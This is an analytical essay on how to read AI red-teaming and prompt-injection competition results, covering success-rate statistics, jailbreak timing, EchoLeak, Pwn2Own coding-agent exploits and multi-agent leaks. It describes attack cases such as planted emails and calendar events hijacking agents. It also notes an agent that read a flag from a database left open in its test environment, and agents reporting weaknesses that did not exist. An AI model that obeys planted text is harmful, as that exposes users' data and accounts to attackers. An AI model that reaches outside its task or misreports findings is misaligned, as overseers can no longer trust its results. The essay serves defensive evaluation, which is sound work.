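The success rates depend less on the competition's length than the totals do, because a rate doesn't change in proportion to time. Most models had at least 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues report that the ranking was largely stable throughout, so an earlier finish would have produced much the same order.

A straight line is weaker evidence of endless new weaknesses, though, because rewordings of a template that worked counted as new successes. Attackers seem to have exploited this. The curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when competitors discovered templates that worked across many scenarios, and those for three other models steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly for the same reason. The largest family of templates accounts for 63 near-identical attacks in the sample of 2,679 that the organisers kept for reruns.

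The event's design also helped keep the line straight. Each new wave of scenarios added easy targets just as the old ones might have been running out, and attackers could break the same scenario more than once. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro about 45 times for each of its 37 scenarios. A curve counting only the first break of each scenario would have levelled off at 37, while the published curve kept climbing. For Opus 4.5, with 13 scenarios broken, it would matter a great deal whether the thirteenth was broken on the second day or the last. Plotting new scenarios broken, or new techniques found, against hours of work would show this much better than plotting all successes against attempts.

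### Estimating what nobody had found yet

A competition's records can also give a rough estimate of how much its attackers had left to discover. The Good-Turing estimate does this using the techniques that turned up exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably others that nobody happened to try, but if every technique turned up repeatedly, the attackers probably found most of what they were going to find.

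The formula divides the number of techniques seen exactly once by the total number of successes to estimate the chance that the next success will use a technique nobody has used yet. Biologists use the same idea to judge how many species a survey has missed. In fuzzing, software testers feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, and they use the idea to estimate the chance that the next input will trigger behaviour not seen before.

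Suppose a competition records 200 successful attacks, reviewers sort them by technique, and ten techniques appear only once. An estimated 10/200, or 5%, of further successes would therefore use a new technique. If 3% of attempts succeed, that is about one new technique every 670 attempts. Now suppose a second competition also records 200 successes, but 60 techniques appear only once. Its estimate is 30%, so at the same success rate, further attempts would turn up new techniques six times as fast. Both organisers could report 200 successful attacks, even though the second competition closed much too early.

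Repeated templates also distort this estimate, making a target look safer. Suppose that 150 of the first competition's 200 successes were one person's rewordings of a single attack that nobody else used. Counting them as one success leaves 51 successes and 11 one-off techniques, which raises the estimate from 5% to 22%. An organiser should therefore count each technique once per person before dividing.

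The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the attacks. With the 27 broad strategies that Dziemian and colleagues used for the Arena, the estimate would be about zero because almost every strategy would appear many times. If every rewording counted as its own technique, it would be near 100%. Neither result would be useful, so the organiser has to choose a level of detail that matters to a defender, for example by grouping two attacks together if one fix would stop both, and publish that choice with the estimate.

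The Good-Turing estimate can't be calculated for a target that nobody broke, because it divides by the number of successes. Like the 3/n limit, it doesn't cover the methods of people who didn't take part, so an event full of amateurs could have an estimate near zero and still have missed everything a specialist would try in the first hour.

### Time to jailbreak

Some testers measure difficulty directly, as the time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. Computer Weekly summarised the increase over several generations of models as from minutes to several hours. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

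How long a model resists jailbreaking depends heavily on the type of request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Companies have worked hardest to block requests on a narrow set of dangerous topics. If a company reports that its model resisted attacks on weapons questions for thousands of hours, that doesn't show how long the same model would resist helping with a scam.

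When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, says the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours.

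Six hours looks alarming next to the demo of February 2025, in which 339 people needed a combined total of more than 2,000 hours to get the first full set of answers. The two targets were different, so the figures can't be compared directly, but much of the gap probably comes from who was attacking. The institute's team are professionals who have had help that outsiders don't get. OpenAI wrote that, in an earlier collaboration on its biological safeguards, it gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, let it read the reasoning of the internal monitoring models and switched off some protections so that the testers could examine the parts separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, since he would have to work out what the safeguards were looking for, but he could also spend a month on it. A buyer can't infer from a competition's total of crowd hours how few expert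 hours would have been enough.

A time to jailbreak is also a single measurement that depends heavily on luck. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of work. A search that took six hours would then be consistent with an average search time anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. If two models were equally hard to break, the search on the second would still take at least r times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + r). A gap of fivefold or more would therefore happen by luck one time in six, which is too often to conclude that safeguards have improved. A gap of 40-fold or more would happen by luck about once in 41 times, so the institute's comparison probably reflects a real difference, even if it rests on one search per model.

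In practice, luck may matter somewhat less than this, because experts build on earlier work instead of starting over every hour. Having several teams work separately on the same model would settle the question, but would take more expert time. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. A buyer could test a claim like that by comparing how many hours several expert teams needed on each model, provided the teams had the same access and attacked the same kinds of request both times.

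## Which parts of the product were open to attack

Companies sell models and the products built on them under the same brand, so two teams can spend the same number of expert hours on what looks like the same system and attack different things.

The target can be the bare model, the model with its safeguards, the agent in its harness, or the deployed product. The deployed product is what the customer uses, and it consists of the agent, its user accounts, its update channel, and the software and services it takes from suppliers.

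In an email assistant, a planted email does harm only if it gets past every layer. Suppose the model follows the instructions in 5% of such emails, the filters miss one in ten of those, and the harness allows the action half the time. One planted email in 400 then does harm. A competition against the bare model would measure a rate of 5%, twenty times the product's rate. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and an adaptive attacker looks for a text that gets past all of them at once. It also leaves out attacks that bypass the model, such as stealing the user's password or tampering with an update.

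### The bare model and its filters

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ran with the providers' default filters off, so its published rates probably overstate the risk for a customer who leaves them on. Anthropic has measured the effect of its own safeguards on Claude Opus 5 working in a browser. According to TheSpaceLab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without the extra safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them on. One safeguard checks what the model reads for injections, and another reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

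If the rate per scenario were 3.7%, about five of the 129 scenarios should have failed, so luck probably doesn't explain why none did. By the 3/n rule, a true rate of about 2% would still be consistent with that result. Anthropic also ran the test on its own defence.

When competitors break a bare model, its users depend on the product's other defences, which may or may not hold. When nobody breaks it, that is good news for every product built on it, but only for attacks that go through the model and only in the same settings. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* shows how much settings can matter. In the tests it describes, attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and 43.5% of the time with it on. A result for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is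 hard to use without knowing which mode the organiser used.

Attacks spread over several turns also succeeded more often, working against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 24.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for single messages. Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model. Cisco sells such protection and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

If a contest leaves the product's filters on, a successful attack has beaten both the model and the filters, so it would probably also work on a product with the same model and weaker filters. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the organiser may not know whether the model or a filter stopped it. Microsoft's 2024 email contest used defences that included a method of marking outside text as data, a classifier that looks for injections, and a language model acting as judge. An attack that failed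 there might still work on the same model without those defences.

*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on an earlier arena competition, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred from one model to another, and concludes that an injection which works in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well". That is too strong for a single attack, which has at most an even chance of transferring by these figures. It may be right for a collection of attacks. If each has a 15% chance of transferring, at least one of ten unrelated attacks will do so about 80% of the time. But the figures are for transfer between models. A deployed agent may also have different tools, filters and permissions, and the attack would have to work despite those too.

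### What one fixed way in leaves out

Organisers make a product look weaker than it is when they switch off its filters, and they can make it look stronger by restricting where and when an attack can happen.

An organiser can settle much of a test in advance, as Gray Swan did when it tested Beam, a model from Reflection AI. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants. It replayed each one up to the point where the agent encounters outside text, and an automated attacker wrote that text. The attacker's goal had to be something the agent could do in a single turn.

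Starting each attack from a recording of the agent's earlier steps makes attacks easy to repeat and compare, but the attacker can't influence those steps, plant a second text or wait for a better moment. Reflection AI adds that a recording made with one model can produce unexpected behaviour when another model takes over halfway through.

A replay can't show an attack that lies dormant between sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, stores its instructions, memories and notes about its user in files that it rereads later. An attacker who gets text into one of these files may be able to steer the agent days afterwards. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports attacks through four such files, with 30 test cases per file. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, attackers got the action they wanted in 86.7% of cases through one file and 46.7% through another. With GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from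 20% to 60%.

Competitors in the Arena had succeeded against the same Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0% of attempts. The attacks and the counting were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse files are than web pages. But a customer who had seen only the Arena's 1.0% would have no warning about the files.

Attacks can also fail to reach the agent because of mistakes in the test itself. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a software defect in one benchmark that dropped 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them but still counted each as a trial. In a test of 1,000 attacks with this defect, only 90 would reach the agent. If 18 of those succeeded, the reported success rate would be 1.8%, but the rate among attacks the agent saw would be 20%.

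A test of a live system may cover only one way in. The developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an experiment in which a man let people attack his OpenClaw assistant by email. About 6,000 attempts failed to get anything out of it. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05% per email. That limit applies only to email, and Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

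### What the harness adds

Reflection AI also ran 11 models in Mirror, its own harness, with and without a short paragraph telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. Attacks on a model called Inkling 1T succeeded in 43.4% of 949 trials without the paragraph, and the rate fell to 1.1% with it. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rate fell from 32.5% to 5.2%. The paragraph reversed the order of the two models, so a buyer who relied on a bare-model ranking would have chosen the more vulnerable one for this harness with the paragraph included.

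The paragraph of new instructions made the models only slightly less useful. On the same set of tasks, the share each model completed when not under attack changed by at most about five percentage points. However, every attack used the same fixed message posing as the user, and no attacker tried to get around the new instructions, a limit that Reflection AI states. A competition against Mirror would probably find higher attack success rates and might rank the two models differently.

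A hijacked agent generally shows that the model, tools and permissions together allowed a harmful action. The same planted text might do nothing in a harness that lacks the tool or requires the user's approval first. But the model still followed the planted text, which is a warning to anyone who gives it similar tools. If nobody hijacks the agent, a company learns little about how safe the same model would be in another harness, particularly one that has more tools or keeps more in memory.

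### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email and documents. An outsider could extract confidential information by sending an employee one email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

The attack depended on several parts of the product. The planted text, in an outsider's email, got past a filter meant to catch injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search function brought that email into the same context as the company's internal documents. Copilot then wrote an answer with confidential data inside a web address, in a form that another protection failed to remove. The employee's browser contacted the address automatically, and a trusted Microsoft service passed the request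 on to the attacker.

The model contributed to the leak by obeying the email, but Microsoft could have stopped the leak at any of the other steps without changing the model. Testing any single part would have been misleading. A test of the model alone would have shown that it could obey a planted email, but not whether data could get out. If someone had tested only the browser's rules, they would have seen the browser contact a trusted Microsoft service, which looks harmless.

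The Arena's scoring would probably have missed the leak as well. Its judging program checked whether the agent had made a particular tool call, command or click. In EchoLeak, the agent only had to write an answer, and the data leaked when the browser displayed that answer. An organiser can count this kind of damage only if the scenario includes the part of the product that causes it.

The case shows that the chain worked in a widely sold product. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers, so the case doesn't show that criminals were using such chains in 2025.

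### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own is a contest in which Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative pays researchers to break into widely used software and hardware. In Berlin, from 14 to 16 May 2026, the targets included three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Contestants attacked the agents as installed software, so they could look for weaknesses anywhere in each program and the developer tools it relies on.

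Pwn2Own's rules differ greatly from an arena's. Teams prepare their attacks beforehand, sometimes for weeks, and demonstrate them live. A team usually gets up to three attempts in a slot of about half an hour and must hand over a white paper explaining the exploit. Vendors then usually have 90 days to release a fix before the Zero Day Initiative publishes the details.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who sat in on some of the disclosures, describes the results:

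| Target | Attempts | New bugs | Collisions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A collision is a working attack that uses a bug somebody has already found. Both collisions on Claude Code involved bugs found earlier in the same contest, which suggests that some of its weaknesses were not hard for skilled teams to find.

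Ten of the 11 attempts therefore exposed a real weakness. In the Arena, coding had the lowest success rate of the three settings, at 2.5%. These results are compatible because they measure different things. Arena competitors submitted thousands of texts to see whether a model would obey them. At Pwn2Own, a team with no working exploit had little reason to attend. The organisers also received more entries than they could admit, and more teams withdrew than they had expected. Ten out of 11 is the success rate of finished attacks that were attempted at the event, and it doesn't show how hard they were to develop.

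According to Trend Micro, the bugs in all three coding agents had similar causes. Some of the common developer tools the agents rely on have gained many powerful features over the years, and these became liabilities once an agent could use them. The agents also prompt users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. A permission prompt protects little if the user can't tell what the command will do.

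Better training of the model might not fix either problem. A win at Pwn2Own is therefore strong evidence about the product but weak evidence about how easily its model can be hijacked. The win is also a reason to check other products that use the same developer tools. A model that resisted every attack in an arena could still be running inside a coding agent that a Pwn2Own team can break.

Contestants also attacked software that companies use to run their own AI systems. One team found two bugs in Ollama, a program for running models locally, one of which was already known but not yet patched. The same team broke into Chroma, a database in which AI applications look up documents. Either exploit could have given an attacker control of the computer running the program. A company whose agent depends on such a program is exposed to that program's flaws, whichever model the agent uses.

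Three of the 13 possible AI targets drew no attempts. Only one team attacked Oracle's AI database, and that team failed. A results list showing only the products that were hacked would make these four look equally secure, but nobody tested three of them, and one team's failure is weak evidence that the fourth is secure.

Contestants who attack an installed copy also don't test the servers that deliver updates, which attackers used against the coding assistant Cline.

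### Complete applications in GreyZone

In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 46 attack scenarios for ten working open-source applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and a smart-home controller. They kept each application's own interfaces, permissions and workflows. Their main aim was to test automated red-teaming services, because a service that finds nothing may have failed to exercise an existing weakness.

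So far they have reported two case studies, both with a service called Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo posed as a colleague and tried to get a secret key out of the coding agent Letta Code. The agent never revealed the key in the ten messages allowed, but it did agree to run a diagnostic check, and Promptfoo used the result to make its next request more plausible.

The other case involved Clawith, a platform on which several agents work for the same company. An ordinary employee could talk to a group assistant but couldn't access a private agent, which held a confidential memo about a planned acquisition. The assistant could contact the private agent. The assistant refused the attacker's early requests, then accepted an unverified claim that a manager had given permission. On the fifth message, it asked the private agent for the information and posted three confidential details in the group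 chat. Its request to the private agent didn't mention who wanted the information or that permission was in doubt.

Testing either agent alone could easily have missed this leak, because the attacker couldn't reach the private agent and the assistant didn't have the memo. The leak happened both because the assistant used poor judgement and because the permission system checked which agent was asking but not on whose behalf.

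One run on each application can't show that Letta Code is safer than Clawith, especially as the two used different models. The email assistant also worked with an imitation of Gmail, and the trading agent with an imitation of a brokerage, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge may leave out behaviour and restrictions of deployed systems. They treat a failed attack as evidence only that the service didn't achieve that particular violation under those conditions, which is the right way to read the Letta Code result.

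### Indirect Prompt Injection Black

Gray Swan relaunched its Arena with its newest competition, a $300,000 challenge called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Gray Swan's *Latest News* dates the launch to 20 October 2026. Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, describes the challenge as a three-week public bug bounty for indirect prompt injection against production agent harnesses. Competitors therefore have to hijack agents in the kind of software that customers use, whereas the Arena's earlier event measured models.

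Reflection AI, a sponsor, also calls it the most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, though Pwn2Own is arguably more realistic for coding agents. If Gray Swan uses simulated environments here too, competitors face a real harness surrounded by invented accounts, emails and web pages. This is a sensible compromise, because a test shouldn't harm real people, but it would hide flaws in the real services the harness connects to.

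Gray Swan's news page lists no results yet. To interpret any results, readers will need to know whether each harness ran with the settings its customers get. In Reflection AI's tests, one paragraph of instructions cut Inkling's failure rate by a factor of about 40, so a production harness without its usual instructions would be much easier to attack. Readers will also need to know how simulated users answered permission prompts. Approving every prompt may overstate the risk to careful users, and refusing every prompt will understate the risk to everyone else.

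The challenge covers one type of attack, planted text. If a harness survives the three weeks, its owner will have better evidence about that danger than the earlier Arena could provide, but none about stolen accounts, compromised updates or the ordinary software bugs that contestants brought to Berlin.

### Reading a scope statement

Before relying on a result, look for the following in the organiser's description of the event:

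- The exact product and version. A model name alone usually means that competitors attacked the bare model.
- Which filters, permission prompts and built-in instructions were on, and whether customers get the same settings.
- Every place where an attacker could put text, and whether he could choose among them or use several.
- Whether the agent kept its memory and files from one attempt to the next.
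- Which accounts, tools and outside services were real and which the organiser simulated.
- The exclusions. Logins, updates and suppliers' software are often among them, and a serious flaw there may not count.
- How many people attacked each target. "Unbroken" can mean that nobody tried.

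## What counted as a success and how the rate was computed

Even when a buyer knows which product competitors attacked, the published success rate depends on what the organiser required competitors to achieve and which total it divided the successes by. One event in 2025 produced correct rates ranging from under 2% to 100%.

### Flags, tool calls and judges

In traditional hacking contests, contestants prove they found a way through by submitting a flag, a secret piece of text that the organiser hides behind a weakness. Organisers of AI competitions more often judge success with a program that looks for a particular tool call, an AI model that scores the agent's reply, or both. Flags are the hardest of these to dispute, but even they don't measure exactly what an attacker wants.

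In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular, which evaluates AI models, describe ten practice websites they built for AI agents to attack. Each site had a weakness modelled on a real break-in and a flag that agents could get by exploiting it. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine of the ten, six of them for less than a dollar per success.

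The testers' definition of "solved" was generous. On three of the nine sites, agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. The testers counted these sites as solved because a run cost about $2 and four or five runs would probably be enough. At 30% per run, at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time. That definition suits an attacker who can keep retrying, but not one who gets only one try before somebody notices.

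One agent also got a flag without breaking into the website. After running out of ideas for attacking the site, it explored its own test environment, found a database that the testers had left open by mistake, and read the flag there. A flag doesn't show how an agent got it, so if the testers had checked only the flag, they would have recorded a successful break-in.

An attacker who finds a flag also knows when to stop. The testers found that agents without one reported weaknesses that didn't exist, exaggerated minor ones and had trouble telling useful access from noise. Real intruders have no flags either, so someone who gets into a company's server has to work out whether anything on it is worth stealing.

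Wiz and Irregular measured part of this difference. In a "broad scope" test, they pointed the agents at the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without naming a target. The agents often found several flags but not all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from site to site and were less likely to follow up a promising lead. Because this test still used flags, it measures only the added cost of not knowing where to look. An attacker who also didn't know what counts as success would presumably spend more.

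In a real case, Wiz's investigators gave an agent three directories to start from and asked it to find how an intruder had got into a customer's system. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the way in. A human investigator then widened the search and found it in about five minutes, on a management page that still had its default password. This is a single case, and the human had the advantage of watching the agent fail. The models were from 2025, and Wiz Research and Irregular say later ones are more capable.

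Competition goals can also be too narrow, which makes systems look safer than they are. Suppose a competitor has to make a shopping agent post a bad review, and the agent reveals the user's home address instead. The competitor scores nothing, but a real attacker can change his goal and might be happy to have the address.

### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan's month-long Agent Red Teaming challenge in spring 2025 illustrates how much the definition of success matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Gray Swan awarded prizes to 161 people.

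The 44 behaviours fell into four groups: leaking confidential information, pursuing forbidden goals, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. In some scenarios competitors talked to the agent directly, for example to get a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In others they planted text in something the agent would read. In one of these, a calendar assistant looked up local events, and the competitor had to write an event description that made it delete all the user's appointments for the year.

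For some behaviours, a program checked the agent's tool calls, for example to see whether it had changed another user's record. For others, three AI models read the conversation and voted, and some behaviours used both methods. Competitors could appeal a limited number of rejections a day, and a stronger AI model reviewed the appeals before any reached the human judge.

Competitors had good reason to appeal when the judges rejected a valid attack, but no reason to appeal when the judges accepted an invalid one, so undeserved successes were more likely to survive than undeserved failures. Zou and colleagues looked through some of the accepted attacks and found several kinds that broke the spirit of the rules. In one scenario, an agent was not allowed to speak French, and the judges accepted an attack that got it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Other competitors supplied the forbidden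 content themselves in encoded form, so the agent only returned what it had been given.

In another of these cases, the agent sold insulin and had instructions to keep to a legal maximum price. To win, a competitor had to make it knowingly exceed that limit. One competitor convinced the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so that ten times the price seemed fair. The organisers regard this as a false success because the agent didn't knowingly break the rules. This case is harder to dismiss, though, because the customers would have overpaid either way and lying to the agent is an obvious tactic for a swindler. Under the organisers' stricter definition, a successful fraud would count as a failed attack.

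### One event, several headlines

People who cite the challenge can choose from several success rates:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.5% to 6.5% | Successes per attempt, from the most to the least resistant model |
| 3.5% | Successes per attempt, all models together |
| 12.7% | Successes per user session |
| 5.7% | Successes per session, direct attacks only |
| 27.1% | Successes per session, planted text only |
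| 100% | Share of behaviours that competitors brought about at least once, on every model |

The rates per attempt come from the organiser's first summary of the results (Gray Swan, 2025), which lists successes and attempts for each model. These add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts. Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions instead, which gives a higher rate if a session can contain several attempts. If both counted the same successes, their 12.7% rate would mean about 490,000 sessions, with an average of between three and four attempts each.

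The 12.7% also depends on how often competitors chose each kind of attack. It corresponds to a mix of about one-third planted-text sessions and two-thirds direct ones. If only a tenth had used planted text, the same agents would have had a combined rate of 7.8%, and an even split would have given 16.4%. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should therefore use the 27.1% rate for planted text instead of the combined figure.

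Attacks using planted text succeeded more often in every group of behaviours where competitors used both routes. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Organisers wrote different scenarios for the two kinds of attack, and those with planted text may have been easier, which could explain some of the gap.

The 100% figure applies to every model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, which had the lowest rate per attempt at 1.47%. It is no use for choosing between models, but it is a better guide than the 1.47% to what a determined attacker can do. The five highest-ranked competitors tied at 924 different breaks each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is exactly 21 models times 44 behaviours, each of the five had presumably broken, within a month, every combination of model and behaviour that counted for the ranking.

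Zou and colleagues then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten, most approached 100%. These figures are much higher than the rates per attempt because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model.

### Models that joined late

Gray Swan added two models towards the end of the challenge, OpenAI's o3 and one whose developer asked to remain anonymous. Attackers made 13,958 attempts on o3, compared with about 100,000 on GPT-4o. Zou and colleagues warn that adding o3 late may have inflated the 2.5% success rate of attacks on it, since competitors had spent weeks finding out what worked on the other models.

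Suppose competitors make 80,000 attempts on a model while they are still learning and succeed 1.5% of the time. They then make another 20,000 with better methods and succeed 4% of the time. The model's overall success rate is 2%. An equally resistant model added at the start of that second stage would have a rate of 4%, because competitors made their early mistakes on other models.

By contrast, joining late lowers the number of successes against a model. Competitors broke o3 only 349 times, fewer than any other model, so a ranking by total breaks would have made it look the most secure. To compare a model that joined late fairly with the others, an organiser could publish every model's rate for the same final week.

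### Attempts, submissions and concealment

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, competitors read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about one attempt in four. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, a fourfold difference that comes only from the choice of denominator.

The rate per submission partly measures how good competitors are at recognising success. Suppose two models each face 1,000 attempts, and 30 succeed against each. If competitors submit 100 attempts on one model and 300 on the other, the rates per submission are 30% and 10%, although the models are equally easy to break. Dziemian and colleagues made the better choice by dividing by all attempts, which avoids this problem. Their rate still counts careless first tries, which real attackers may make on their own accounts, where the victim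 never sees them. The success rate of polished attacks is probably more useful to a bank that wants to know what share of the malicious emails reaching its agent will work.

The Arena also required attacks to stay hidden from the user, which lowered the rates. For most scenarios, an attack counted only if the AI judge scored the agent's reply above seven out of ten on every criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply satisfied the judge in about 53% of those, giving the published rate of 8.5%.

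Only about 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions satisfied the AI judge, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. These figures are approximate because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two judges. Opus 4.5 is still much harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap shrinks from seventeenfold to about eightfold.

Which rate matters depends on the damage the attack does. If an agent posts the wrong review, the user can delete it once he finds out, so concealment is a large part of the harm. If the agent sends his passwords to a stranger, it's too late by the time he finds out. Organisers could easily publish both rates.

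### How prizes shape the attempts

Repeat breaks earned no extra points in the Agent Red Teaming challenge, so competitors had good reason to move on after a success and keep trying where they had failed. The attempt counts fit this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the second most resistant model, received the most attempts, 118,905. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the least resistant, received 76,228, presumably because people finished with it sooner.

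A rule like this can greatly change the success rate. Suppose competitors can elicit one behaviour from a model in half of all attempts and another in 1%. If they make 100 attempts on each, they can expect 51 successes in 200 attempts, a rate of about 25%. If they stop after the first success on each, they need on average two attempts for the easy behaviour and 100 for the hard one, which gives two successes in 102 attempts, or about 2%.

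The same model can have different success rates under different prize rules. Paying for only one break per behaviour lowers the rate because most attempts go to the hardest behaviours. Paying for every break raises it because competitors can repeat whatever is easiest. Competitors in the real challenge didn't follow the incentive this strictly, and some models' breaks came from many people each doing the same behaviour once. But comparing rates from two events with different prize rules is still risky, even if the models and scenarios are identical.

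### Many copies of one attack

Counting successes also rewards people for repeating one strategy, as with the reworded templates in the Arena. Dziemian and colleagues saw no clearly right way to correct for this, so they left the repeated attempts in. The repetition matters if a developer uses the successes to train a defence.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether more successful attacks make a better defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and kept every attack that worked. Both tools use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many attacks and is rewarded when one works.

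PISmith broke 69% of the tasks on Qwen and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then used two training methods to teach each model to resist one collection or the other, and tested the trained models with three kinds of attack that were in neither collection. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

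| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's larger collection | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama, supervised training | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen, supervised training | 5 | 6 |

In three of the four tests, the larger collection produced the weaker defence. Two of those three were on Llama, where PISmith had collected only 7% more attacks than RL-Hammer (1,783 against 1,671), so they are little evidence of how size matters. On Qwen, where the collections differed more, the larger one produced the weaker defence in one test and the stronger defence in the other. Only the gap of 19 to 11 is large, and if the two defences were equally good, a gap at least that big would occur by chance about one time in ten. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*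 adds that the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen, so the rates apply only to tasks already known to be vulnerable.

The researchers have better evidence for their explanation that both tools kept finding the same few tricks. An AI model described how each successful attack worked, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into strategies. At regular intervals during the attack runs, another AI model graded, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen levelled off at around 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two intervals, though both tools kept producing successful attacks.

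He and colleagues then built a tool that earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new strategy, and its score reached about 0.6. Agents trained on its attacks also resisted better, and were hijacked on at most 10% of the same tasks under persistent attack. But the researchers had changed the training method too, so the greater variety of attacks may explain only part of the improvement. They have not checked the AI grader against human judgement.

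These were programs, but people paid per break have a similar incentive, and one person wrote the Arena's largest family of near-identical attacks. If a vendor says it has trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask, as Help Net Security also recommends, how many different techniques those attacks used.

The study also showed why a defence shouldn't be judged by its attack success rate alone. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks gave Llama its lowest rate, with six hijackings in 40 tasks, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 40% to 15%. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack but not very useful, so an attack success rate should be reported with the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

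### Documented flaws at DEF CON 2024

At DEF CON in August 2024, the organisers defined success differently. Entrants had to document a flaw in the OLMo model by showing that it systematically fell short of the claims in its documentation, so a single bad answer didn't count.

The difference is partly statistical. For example, the documentation said that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One answer doesn't contradict this, because the model can answer five in a hundred and still meet that standard. Ten or more answers in a hundred would be evidence against the claim, because a model with a 95% refusal rate would give that many only about 3% of the time.

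The hundred questions also have to represent the group fairly, because anyone can get a refusal rate below 95% by picking only questions the model answers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took part in the event and asks whether the documentation should change if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. Someone who tests enough small groups will eventually find one with a low refusal rate by luck.

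Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. According to *To Err is AI*, the organisers' account of the event, assessing each report was like a small peer review. Judges asked whether the problem was important, whether it contradicted the documentation and whether the evidence supported it. The system logged every prompt and reply, so entrants couldn't hide the attempts in which the model behaved well.

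Most reports failed at the first stage, usually because they showed a single example of a known problem. To keep people interested, the judges added a $50 prize for interesting single examples and kept the $500 prize for systematic flaws. Entrants then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect the $50 prize, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks. Both decisions annoyed one security engineer, but he later documented systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all. The organisers think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

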